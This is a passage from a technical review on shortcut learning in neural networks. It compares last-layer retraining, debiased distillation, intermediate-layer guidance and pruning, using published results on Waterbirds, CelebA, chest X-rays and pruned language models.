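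The depth also depends on the network's architecture. Convolutional networks generally encoded the cue later than DeiT-Ti did. VGG-11 did 72% of its encoding of the digit in its fourth block. The data set and the architecture together explain more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happens, so there is no fixed depth at which to remove a shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov also changed the learning rate of individual blocks or froze most of the network. Their measures helped to predict which of these changes reduced the shortcut, but left much of the variation unexplained.

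The starting weights also affect where a shortcut is encoded and how much it raises the error. The first block's share of the encoding was 23.7% when DeiT-Ti started from random weights, compared with 1.1% when it started from ImageNet weights. With random starting weights, the digit raised the error from 18.7% to 63.3%, an increase about three times as large as with ImageNet weights. Copying weights from a teacher that never saw the cue can thus make a shortcut less harmful, at least when all the weights are copied and the student is as large as the teacher.

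*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026), a benchmark for sound, finds signs of a shortcut at the very start of the network. It mixes sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner. A classifier receives a few labelled recordings of each class and must label new ones. Each class keeps its backgrounds in matched tests, while in mismatched tests the backgrounds change, and a background heard with one class may return with another.

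Abu Ayoub and colleagues attached simple classifiers to successive stages of two convolutional networks, Conv64F and the larger ResNet12. With five labelled recordings per class, the spurious gap after the first stage was already 4.9 to 7.7 points in Conv64F and 5.4 to 8.2 points in ResNet12. It was about 10 points at ResNet12's final output. With one labelled recording per class, the gap after ResNet12's first stage was smaller, at 0.1 to 2.8 points.

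They conclude that the networks encode the spurious correlation from the first stage onwards. A more cautious reading is that the background is available from the first stage. An early layer passes on much of its input, including the background, and a classifier that compares recordings will use whatever they share. A first stage with random weights might produce a similar gap, and testing one would show how much of the effect comes from training.

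### Retraining only the last layer

If the last layer causes most of a network's reliance on a shortcut, replacing that layer should remove most of the reliance. Kirichenko and colleagues replace it using a method they call deep feature reweighting. They freeze every other layer of a trained network and fit a new last layer on a small data set with groups of equal size.

Suppose the layers below supply two features for Waterbirds. One is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the other is +1 for water and −1 for land. A last layer trained on biased data might compute

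score = 2 · bird + 3 · background

and answer "waterbird" when the score is positive. A waterbird on land then scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the network gets it wrong. In balanced data the background says nothing about the label, so refitting moves its weight towards zero. The same bird then scores about 2, and the network gets it right, although neither feature has changed. Real networks come close to this simple picture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores for Waterbirds pictures were roughly the score for the bird plus the score for the background.

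The method matched or beat the best existing ones on standard shortcut benchmarks, so the layers below must contain the core features found in the test with grey backgrounds. That test gave much the same result even when every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird was on land. Worst-group accuracy was then 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% on pictures with grey backgrounds. These networks had started from ImageNet weights, so some of their knowledge of birds may have come from that earlier training.

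In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, so pretraining cannot explain the results. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and a harder image in the bottom half as the core feature. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier fitted to the same frozen features could still identify the bottom image well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the halves agreed in only 99% of the training pictures, the new classifier could identify all three kinds of image almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. The core feature can be missing from the layers below the classifier, but mainly when the correlation is perfect and the core feature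 is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

A new last layer helps only if the data used to fit it are better balanced than the original training data. Earlier work had reported gains even from held-out pictures with the same imbalance, and Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that the network treats pictures it has already seen differently from new ones. When the held-out data had exactly the same group balance as the training data, retraining did not improve on ordinary training.

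Hill and colleagues found that two methods which seem to work without balanced groups in fact balance them indirectly. One, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the original network's probability for the correct label. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Most pictures with a low p contradict the shortcut, so the method increases their share of the total weight without group labels.

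The audio results also suggest that the method used to turn features into labels can matter more than the features themselves. Abu Ayoub and colleagues kept CLAP, a large pretrained audio network, frozen and changed only this method. With five labelled recordings per class, the gap was 8.3 points when they compared each new recording with the average of each class, and 1.8 points when they used a method that also draws on similarities among the unlabelled test recordings.

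### Copying a debiased last layer into a smaller student

If the last layer matters so much, a student might benefit from copying it from a teacher that has already learned to resist the shortcut. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, propose a method called DeTT that does this:

1. Train a large teacher to resist the shortcut. Lee and Lee mostly use group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that reduces the loss on whichever group is doing worst. It needs a group label for every training example.
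2. Copy the teacher's last layer into the student and freeze it. If the student's list of features is shorter than the teacher's, insert a small trainable module, called a projector, to convert one into the other.
3. Train an ordinary network of the student's size on the biased data, and note which examples it gets wrong. Most of these contradict the shortcut.
4. Train the rest of the student to reproduce the features that the teacher feeds into its last layer, giving the examples from step 3 extra weight.

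The loss in step 4 is the average over the training examples x of

w(x) · ‖Π(φ_S(x)) − φ_T(x)‖²

where φ_S(x) and φ_T(x) are the student's and the teacher's features, Π is the projector, and w(x) is 1 for most examples and up to 50 for those from step 3. If the ordinary network misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land, a weight of 50 makes them count as 2,800 pictures. The labels serve only to pick out these examples. Lee and Lee also need a small validation set with group labels to choose the weight, and on Waterbirds the choice matters a great deal. Worst-group accuracy was 76.6% with a weight of 5 and 87.5% with a weight of 50.

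For images, the teacher was a ResNet-50 and the student a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights. For text, they were BERT and DistilBERT. Apart from the last layer, no student received weights from its debiased teacher. The text tasks were to recognise toxic comments (CivilComments), where mentions of groups such as religions are the spurious feature, and to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither (MultiNLI), where the spurious feature is negation. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent:

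| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair) | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Student, labels only | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student, labels and teacher's outputs | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Student, teacher's outputs only | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Copied last layer, no extra weight | 71.4 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
| DeTT | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |

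The third row shows that biased distillation data can produce a biased student even when the teacher is debiased. On Waterbirds, a student trained equally on labels and the teacher's outputs was almost 23 points worse than its teacher. Removing the labels recovered 17 of those points, so most of the bias came from the labels.

DeTT was the best of these methods on all four data sets, but the copied layer may deserve less of the credit than the method's name suggests. Lee and Lee also trained students on the teacher's outputs alone, with extra weight on the difficult examples but no copied layer. These students reached 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, within about a point of DeTT, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Without the extra weight, copying the last layer did worse on Waterbirds than ordinary distillation from the teacher's outputs. Lee and Lee regard both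 ingredients as essential, but their image results support the extra weight more strongly.

The copied layer seems to help more on MultiNLI, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 64.1% even without the extra weight. However, the student trained on the teacher's outputs alone had an average accuracy of only 57.3%, against the teacher's 80.3%. It had not learned the task well, so some of the gain may come from learning the task better overall rather than from relying less on negation.

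DeTT's results also depend on the teacher. When the teacher was debiased by a different method, the DeTT student reached 77.0% on Waterbirds, lower than the 80.5% reached by a student trained with that method and no teacher.

In another test, Lee and Lee matched the features on ImageNet pictures instead of the biased data, without labels or extra weights. Worst-group accuracy was 80.6% on CelebA and 82.1% on Waterbirds, well above the 71.4% on Waterbirds from matching features on the biased pictures without extra weights. A last layer that ignores the background helps only if the student learns to supply the right features, and the pictures used for matching affect whether it does.

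### Guiding the layers in between

Another approach corrects the student's intermediate layers during training, without copying any of the teacher's weights. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* uses a teacher fine-tuned for the same task on a small, clean data set. A linear probe on each intermediate layer of both networks estimates the diagnosis from that layer's output. The student's loss adds the usual label loss to the divergences between the two networks' estimates, at the probes and at the final output. The student is as large as the teacher or larger.

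The probes also show where a shortcut appears. The researchers added artificial cues to chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung, using either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place. A biased network became far too confident in its earliest layers when the cue was noise, but mainly in later layers when it was a square. This is presumably because recognising a shape takes more processing than detecting noise.

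They measured reliance on the cue by comparing how many sick patients the network detected when the cue agreed with the diagnosis and when it did not. A difference of 1 means that it found all the patients in the first group and none in the second. These are the results for a ResNet-18 trained on X-rays in which the cue always matched the diagnosis:

| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
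|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Teacher guides the final output only | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Teacher also guides five intermediate layers | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| No teacher, intermediate layers kept unsure | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Clean training data | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Guiding the intermediate layers worked much better than guiding the final output alone. Guiding five layers, with a new random selection for each pass through the data, worked about as well as guiding all 17. The method nearly eliminated reliance on the squares, but was less successful with noise. On a second data set, of skin lesions, it reduced the difference for noise from 1.00 to 0.07.

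The fourth row complicates the explanation. Those students had no teacher, and their training only discouraged the intermediate layers from being confident about either diagnosis. This reduced reliance on the cue by a similar amount for noise and the fixed square. The specialist teacher more clearly improved accuracy. For the fixed square, the student ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one 75% of the time with the teacher, compared with 68% without it.

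The teacher doesn't need much data. On the skin images, 56 clean examples were enough for a substantial reduction. But those examples have to be nearly free of simple cues. When noise or a fixed square appeared in just 5% of the sick patients' X-rays in the teacher's data, the student did noticeably worse. A moving square made little difference even when it appeared in 15% of them.

### Copying the first layers

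Weight selection and Inheritune both copy the teacher's first layers when the student is shallower. No experiment here tests how this affects a shortcut, so the following is inference.

If the teacher relies on a shortcut, copying its first layers probably transfers the cue but not the last layer, where most of the damage occurs. A student for a new task needs a new last layer anyway. Training the rest of the student on data that break the correlation should leave little lasting harm, as it did for DeiT-Ti with a biased first half. If the data repeat the correlation, the copied layers would already represent the cue, and the new last layer would learn to rely on it.

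Copying early layers from a teacher trained on data without the cue may give a student some protection, more against a simple mark or texture than against something like gender. The protection is likely to be weaker than in the counterfactual experiments, because the student's copied layers would keep learning from biased pictures and could pick up the cue themselves, whereas the clean blocks in those experiments kept learning from clean pictures.

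A teacher debiased while learning from biased data is a different case. When Lee and Lee plotted the features of their debiased Waterbirds teacher, an early layer still grouped the pictures by background, and only the features entering the last layer clearly separated them by type of bird. This evidence is visual and comes from one network, but it suggests that copying such a teacher's first layers would pass on the background cue and leave out much of what made the teacher robust. That would fit the small and uncertain gains Cheng and colleagues got from copying the first few layers of shortcut-resistant teachers.

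The choice of layers should therefore matter most for shallow students. DistilBERT's rule of keeping every second layer would also copy late layers, where a cue such as gender forms. For ViT-S and ViT-T, weight selection copies weights from all twelve layers, so only the choice of positions within each layer could keep a cue out.

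## Does making a network smaller make it rely more on shortcuts?

Making a network smaller can increase its reliance on a shortcut, but the effect depends on the method. Pruning can remove 90% of an image classifier's weights while adding little bias, and removing certain neurons can reduce it. The effect is clearer in students that are small from the start. In one experiment, they relied on a planted cue about twice as much as their teacher did, whether or not they learned from the teacher's outputs. Most of the pruning experiments set individual weights to zero and leave the network's width and depth unchanged, so they are only indirect evidence about students made by weight selection.

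### What pruned networks forget

A heavily pruned network can be almost as accurate as the full one. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked at where the extra errors fall. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, starting from random weights and removing the smallest ones during training. Removing 90% of the weights lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 72.6%. In 637 of the 1,000 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains.

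They also found that, at 90% sparsity (with 90% of the weights set to zero), about 10% of the test pictures usually got a different label from the pruned networks than from the full ones. These pictures were already hard for the full networks, which got only 39.8% of them right. People who examined a sample judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these pictures, compared with 9% of other pictures. So part of what networks lose when pruned is the ability to reproduce doubtful labels.

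Pruned networks were also less accurate than full networks on altered pictures. At 90% sparsity, their accuracy was 40% lower on pictures with one type of noise, but only 8% lower on pictures with changed brightness.

These tests are relevant because pictures that contradict a shortcut are usually rare in the training data, and pruning seems to hurt rare cases most. But none of them measures how much a network relies on a shortcut, and a network can do worse on rare pictures without relying on the shortcut more.

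The faces in CelebA show the difference. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise blond hair. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures and blond women 14%, so gender is a potential shortcut. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors changed unevenly. The figures for the pruned networks below are calculated from the reported relative increases, and "women" means all faces not labelled male:

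| Error | Full network | 95% pruned | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a non-blond man blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.54% |
| Calls a non-blond woman blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6.32% |
| Misses a blond man | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8.41% |
| Misses a blond woman | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40.30% |

The 49.54% relative increase for men amounts to less than half a percentage point because it starts from a very low rate. The largest absolute increase, 7.7 points, is in the last row.

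Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies existing bias, sacrificing rare cases to preserve overall accuracy. But their results look more like a general loss of ability to recognise hair colour, with uneven effects, than like stronger reliance on gender. A network that relied more on gender should call fewer men blond and more women blond. The pruned networks did miss more blond men, as this predicts, but they also called more non-blond men blond and missed more blond women.

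### How much pruning is too much?

Later experiments on the same faces found much less harm. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks to predict all 40 of CelebA's attributes at once, such as wavy hair or an oval face. Average accuracy was 90.4% for the full networks, 91.0% for those with 90% of their weights removed, and 91.1% for those with 99.5% removed.

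Their main measure, bias amplification, compares a network's predictions with the true labels. If women make up 80% of the people with wavy hair in the test pictures but 85% of the people the network labels as having wavy hair, the bias amplification is 0.05. Bias amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity and more clearly beyond that. The authors conclude that a network can be cut to less than 10% of its weights without a substantial increase in bias.

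Iofinova and colleagues attribute their more accurate pruned networks to longer training and a better way of choosing which weights to remove. They removed the smallest weights in the whole network, while Hooker and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer. The two groups also measured bias differently, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The training task mattered at least as much as the pruning. For the oval-face attribute, an unpruned network's gender bias amplification was about 0.04 when it learned all 40 attributes and 0.15 when it learned only that one. In general, an unpruned network trained on a single attribute was about as biased as one trained on all 40 with 99.5% of its weights pruned. Pruning the single-attribute networks made little further difference to their bias. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that learning many attributes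 encourages more varied features, and that extreme pruning removes this advantage.

Some of the bias came from the threshold above which a network's output counts as a prediction that an attribute is present. Pruned networks didn't predict the rarer value of an attribute often enough. When Iofinova and colleagues adjusted each threshold so that the network predicted the attribute as often as it actually occurred, bias amplification almost disappeared at up to 90% sparsity, even though the adjustment used no information about gender or age.

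The researchers also planted a shortcut in the training pictures by turning some grey or adding a small yellow square, mostly when the face had the attribute that the network was learning. The split was 95 to 5 for blond hair and smiling, and 65 to 35 for oval faces and big noses. In the test set, the cue was equally common with and without the attribute. Every network, pruned or not, became much more biased, and pruning increased the effect only slightly. This is the most direct test of whether pruning strengthens a shortcut, and the training data mattered far more than the number of weights.

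Most of these networks also started from random weights and were pruned during training. When Iofinova and colleagues instead pruned fully trained networks and trained them further, which is closer to starting a student from copied weights, they got similar results. But the pruned networks kept their original shape, so a dense network with a tenth as many weights might behave differently.

### Stereotypes in pruned language models

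A language model can also rely on a group label instead of the information it is given. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three models on questions that the accompanying text does not answer. For example, the text might mention an older and a younger person without indicating which of them is forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown". The other two options each name one of the people, and one of these options matches a stereotype.

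They pruned the models in several ways. The most effective at preserving language ability was Wanda, which scores each weight as

importance = |W| · ‖X‖

where W is the weight and ‖X‖ is the overall size of the input it multiplies, measured on a sample of text. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights, and the models received no further training. These are the percentages of answers:

| Model | Stereotyped, full | Stereotyped, 50% pruned | Stereotyped, 70% pruned | "Unknown", full | "Unknown", 70% pruned |
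|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (9 billion weights) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 33.2 | 92.9 | 33.7 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 28.2 | 51.9 | 40.5 | 60.5 | 26.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 14.9 | 14.4 | 38.1 | 79.8 | 27.0 |

At 50% sparsity, only Mistral changed much. Its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, well above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options. Its perplexity, a standard measure of language ability, rose by only 3.5% and would not have revealed the problem.

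At 70%, all three models gave more stereotyped answers than before, but this is weaker evidence that their stereotypes had strengthened. The pruned Gemma-2 chose each option about a third of the time, as it would by guessing at random. Among the answers that named a person, the stereotyped share fell from 92% to 50% for Gemma-2, 71% to 55% for Mistral and 74% to 52% for Phi-3.5-mini. The models had mainly lost the ability to recognise that the text did not contain the answer.

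Rath and Maliakkal also asked each question five times and report that, among questions the full model had never given a stereotyped answer to, 47–59% received at least one after 70% pruning. A model guessing independently each time would give at least one stereotyped answer to 87% of questions (1 − (⅔)⁵), so this figure doesn't show that pruning created a new stereotype either. The best evidence is the result for Mistral at 50% pruning, which did not appear in the other two models.

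Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied shortcuts in compressed language models more directly in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. They compressed BERT by pruning and by distillation. The compressed models performed about as well as the originals on in-distribution data but worse on out-of-distribution data, and they overfitted to examples that a shortcut can solve. Unlike the CelebA results, this suggests that compression can make a model rely more on shortcuts. But comparing a compressed model with its original cannot show whether the smaller size or the compression method is responsible.

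### Less biased networks inside biased ones

If a network has learned both the shortcut and the core feature, pruning could in principle remove one and keep the other. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. They then searched for a subnetwork (the network with some of its weights removed) and found one that did well when the colours no longer matched the labels. According to their slides, the search used data with the same distribution as the out-of-distribution test. It showed that a less biased subnetwork existed, but someone with only biased data can't find it the same way.

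Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, explain why ordinary pruning tends to miss it. They analyse a linear classifier with one core feature, which is always right, and many spurious ones, each of which agrees with the label with probability p. In their upper limit on the training error, the benefit of keeping a spurious weight is proportional to

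2p − 1

For a cue that is right 95% of the time, this factor is 0.9, so a pruning method that aims to keep training error low is likely to keep the cue. When the cue is right only half the time, the factor is zero and the weight is useless. A search therefore needs enough examples that contradict the shortcut, or has to count the few available ones more heavily.

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, do the latter. They freeze a trained network and attach an adjustable number to each neuron or image filter, which decides whether to keep it. Training changes only these numbers, so as to reduce

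L = L_balanced + γ · I

L_balanced is the label loss with extra weight on pictures that contradict the cue. With ten classes and a cue that is right for 99% of the training pictures, each contradicting picture counts 891 times as much as one that agrees with the cue. The second term, I, estimates how much information about the cue a separate classifier can extract from the network's final features, and γ sets the weight of this term.

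They tested the method on digits with coloured backgrounds and on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own type of image corruption. The table gives accuracy in percent on test pictures where the cue is uninformative, averaged over three runs:

| Data set | Training pictures that fit the cue | Full network | Subnetwork | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% | 88.9 | 95.7 | 19% |
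| Digits | 99.5% | 75.1 | 91.2 | 30% |
| Digits | 99.7% | 66.1 | 88.3 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 47.2 | 55.4 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 33.4 | 42.8 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 26.9 | 23.1 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.0 | 21.9 | 78% |

The subnetworks beat the full networks on digits at every level, without any change to the remaining weights. On the harder CIFAR-10 task, they did so only when at least 2% of the training pictures contradicted the cue. With fewer such pictures, the full network may not have learned enough about the objects themselves for a good subnetwork to exist.

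The gain in accuracy depended on what was removed. When De Moura Matos and colleagues instead removed the filters with the smallest weights from the digit network, the smaller network never became more accurate than the full one. More than half of the gain came from the extra weight on contradicting pictures. When they used a balanced validation set to choose the best subnetwork, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the full network to 91.9% with neither the extra weight nor the second term, 96.0% with the extra weight alone, and 96.1% with both.

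The method normally needs a label for the cue in every training picture. On CelebA's blond-hair classification task, De Moura Matos and colleagues replaced these labels with the predictions of a network trained for only one epoch, assuming it had learned mainly the shortcut. Accuracy still rose from 76.5% to 85.1%, with about two thirds of the weights removed.

This method removes whole neurons and filters, so it produces a smaller network that starts from copied weights. De Moura Matos and colleagues then trained some of these networks further on the same biased pictures, again counting the contradicting ones more heavily. In the CIFAR-10 test where 99% of pictures fitted the cue, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 42.4%, compared with 26.9% for the full network. A small student can therefore take all its starting weights from a biased teacher and end up less biased. To find out how much the copied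 weights contributed, one would need to train a randomly initialised network of the same shape, counting the contradicting pictures just as heavily.

How the large network learns before pruning may also matter. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates made networks both less reliant on spurious features and easier to compress, across a range of data sets, models and optimisers. They trace the effect partly to confident mistakes on examples that contradict the shortcut. This is plausible because confident mistakes produce much larger corrections. The label loss is 0.9 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.4, and 4.6 when it gives it a probability of 0.01.

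This fits the box experiments of Lubana and colleagues, in which a large learning rate erased the cue. But a large learning rate may be more useful for training a teacher than for training the student afterwards, since copied weights can need small steps to preserve what they contain.

### Small students and a planted cue

The traffic experiment by Abbasi, mentioned earlier, tested a planted cue at several levels of reliability. Its networks had to distinguish 102 web services by features such as the size and timing of data packets. The planted cue was an extra input with eight possible values, each shared by 12 or 13 services, so it narrowed down the answer without settling it. The table shows how far the classification score fell when the cue switched from right to wrong:

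| How often the cue was set correctly in training | Teacher (2.3 million weights) | Student, labels only (101,000) | Student, distilled (101,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

In the first two rows, both students relied on the cue almost twice as much as the teacher. When the cue was always right, all three networks relied on it heavily, the students about 1.1 times as much as the teacher. Averaged over the last two rows, the distilled student relied on the cue 0.032 less than the student trained on labels alone, whereas Abbasi had predicted that distillation would increase reliance on it.

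The comparison with the teacher is less controlled than the one between the two students. The teacher was larger, but it also had a different arrangement of layers and trained for 10 epochs rather than the students' 20. Abbasi attributes the students' higher reliance on shortcuts to their smaller size. That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment used only one student size, so it can't show how reliance changes as a network shrinks.

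A smaller network could rely more on a cue because it is worse at the rest of the task. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the traffic gives a large network odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one, but a small network only 4 to 1. If a cue is right 90% of the time and is independent of the other evidence, it multiplies the odds of the answer it points to by 9. When the cue points to the wrong answer, the odds in favour of the right one fall to 20 to 9 for the large network and 4 to 9 for the small one. The small network then gets the answer wrong, although both networks give the cue the same weight.

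Abbasi also tested whether a teacher's shortcut could affect a student that was never given the cue. The teacher received the cue as an extra input. The student received the same traffic without the cue and learned from the teacher's outputs. The control student learned from a teacher trained with a meaningless version of the cue.

A shortcut-reliant teacher made its student more overconfident. The student's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose by 0.86 percentage points. Its classification score did not change, and it became slightly better at detecting services missing from its training data, though Abbasi had predicted the opposite.

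The student could not have learned to use an input it never received. It acquired a side effect of the teacher's shortcut, probably because a teacher with access to a reliable cue gives more extreme probabilities. The effect is small, but it is evidence of inheritance because the students differed only in their teachers.

### Why a capacity effect is not inheritance

A capacity effect comes from the student's size and would appear without any teacher. It is easy to mistake for inheritance because both can make a student rely on a shortcut more than its teacher does. If the student inherited the shortcut, a teacher that relies on it less should help. If the cause is limited capacity, the student may still learn the shortcut from its own data even when the teacher doesn't use it, so a better remedy is a larger student or training data in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

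The same applies to copied weights, which is why the controls described earlier are all the same size as the student.

Even with those controls, the result can mislead, because copying can strengthen the student's response to both the traffic and the cue. In the example with two possible answers, the small network had odds of 4 to 1 from the traffic and 9 to 1 from the cue. Suppose copied weights raise these to 15 to 1 and 12 to 1. The student has inherited a stronger response to the cue, but when the cue is wrong, the odds are now 15 to 12 in favour of the right answer. The student therefore answers correctly where the randomly initialised one failed, and counting only errors would suggest that it relies less on the shortcut. Detecting the inheritance would require measuring how far the cue shifts each student's odds.

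## Which shortcuts does a distilled student learn, and do the teacher's weights change this?

A distilled student tends to learn the simplest cue that predicts the teacher's outputs on the student's training data, even a cue the teacher doesn't use. It can also learn the teacher's biases if its training data include examples where those biases change the teacher's outputs. Copying the teacher's weights should make the student more like its teacher, whether the teacher is robust or biased. In the main experiment on copying weights, robustness improved only slightly, and some of the published figures are inconsistent.

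### Matching outputs favours the easiest cue

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues added two spurious cues to photographs to see which of the three features a student would learn to use. They joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. When the clothing is informative, its class number matches the photograph's, so aeroplanes appear with T-shirts. The other cue is a box of random pixels whose position in the photograph can depend on the class. The photograph, clothing and box can each be informative or not, which gives seven kinds of data set with at least one informative feature. Wu and colleagues trained teachers and students on all 49 pairings of these kinds. Both networks were ResNet-18s, and the students learned only from the teacher's outputs, without labels or copied weights.

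They then tested each student on pictures where only some features still matched the class. When the box was informative in both the teacher's and the student's data, the student identified the class from the box almost perfectly and learned little about the photograph. The teacher had done the same, so we can't tell from this case whether the student inherited the shortcut or learned it afresh. Students could also learn cues that their teachers had never used. If the teacher relied on the box, and the student's pictures had both the box and informative clothing, the student could learn to recognise the clothing too, because it predicted the teacher's answers.

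A second experiment used a teacher that had learned only the main task, not the shortcut. The task was to tell whether one part of a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. Other digits in the string indicated which part to count. As a shortcut, Wu and colleagues added a short extra string that was easier to count and gave the same answer in a chosen share of the student's training examples. Students learned the main task more slowly as the shortcut became more common, and they never learned it when the shortcut worked in every training example.

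A student can match a sound teacher quite well by using a shortcut. Suppose a teacher uses only the bird, and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 when the bird is clearly visible and 0.70 when reeds hide half of it. In the student's data, all waterbirds are on water and all landbirds are on land. A student that uses only the background must give both waterbirds the same probability, and the best choice is the average, 0.825. Its average divergence from the teacher is then about 0.06, compared with 0.29 for a student that always outputs 0.5. Using the background therefore removes about 80% of the divergence, and the student can reduce only the remaining 20% by using the bird.

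Wu and colleagues tried two ways of making the student follow the teacher's reasoning more closely. Jacobian matching adds the penalty

‖J_s(x) − J_t(x)‖²

where J_s(x) and J_t(x) record how much each of the student's and the teacher's outputs would change if each part of the input x changed slightly. If the teacher ignores the box, small changes to the box hardly affect its outputs, so a student that relies on the box incurs a penalty. This helped students learn the hard counting task faster, but its effect on the image task was subtle.

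Contrastive distillation instead trains the student's final features so that they can be matched to the teacher's features for the same picture. It strongly suppressed the box cue unless the box was informative in both data sets, and it brought the students' outputs closest to their teachers'. However, the students trained more slowly, with an accuracy penalty of around 40% after a fixed number of epochs.

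### Sound teachers and biased data

The same problem appears with larger teachers and students built for small devices. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled only the ability to tell apart five kinds of bird, such as flamingos and cranes, from classifiers trained on all of ImageNet. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some or all of the pictures. The digit indicated the kind of bird during training but was random during testing. The students started from random weights.

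The simplest method matched only the outputs. Four others also matched the internal activations at four layers, each in a different way. The table gives accuracy in percent on the test pictures, where guessing would score 20%:

| Teacher and student | Pictures with a digit | Teacher | Outputs only | Best of three other layer methods | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 0% | 98.0 | 90.8 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
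| | 50% | 97.6 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| | 100% | 97.2 | 45.6 | 61.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | 0% | 98.4 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| | 50% | 98.0 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 92.7 |
| | 100% | 98.4 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B, EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 99.6 | 91.9 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| | 50% | 99.6 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 92.1 |
| | 100% | 99.6 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

The digits hardly affected the teachers. But when every training picture had a digit, students trained only on the teachers' outputs did little better than chance in the last case. When only half the pictures had digits, these students still lost 7 to 27 points.

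SubDistill, the method that held up best, first finds the directions in the teacher's activations that matter most for telling the five birds apart. It then trains the student to reproduce the teacher's activations along those directions. The loss at each layer is proportional to

‖V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T)‖²

Here a_S and a_T are the student's and the teacher's activations, and μ_S and μ_T are their averages. U selects the relevant directions, and V rotates the student's activations to line up with them. V can only rotate, so it cannot mask a mismatch by stretching or discarding parts of the student's activations.

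Matching layers was not enough by itself, since the other three layer-matching methods did little better than matching outputs in the two harder cases. Chormai and colleagues attribute SubDistill's advantage to closer alignment with the teacher. To check this, they covered or replaced one part of a picture at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. When every training picture had a digit on it, only SubDistill's students, of the students they examined, tended to rely on the same parts of the picture as the teacher. The others relied mainly on the digit.

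This is good evidence that a sound teacher does not guarantee a sound student, but weaker evidence that SubDistill is a practical remedy. Chormai, Müller and Montavon helped develop SubDistill, and they tuned it and its competitors on validation pictures with random digits, which someone unaware of the shortcut would not have. They trained no students on labels alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the teacher's outputs made students rely more or less on the digit. In the DeTT experiments on Waterbirds, students trained on labels alone did worse than distilled ones.

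### What the student takes from its teacher

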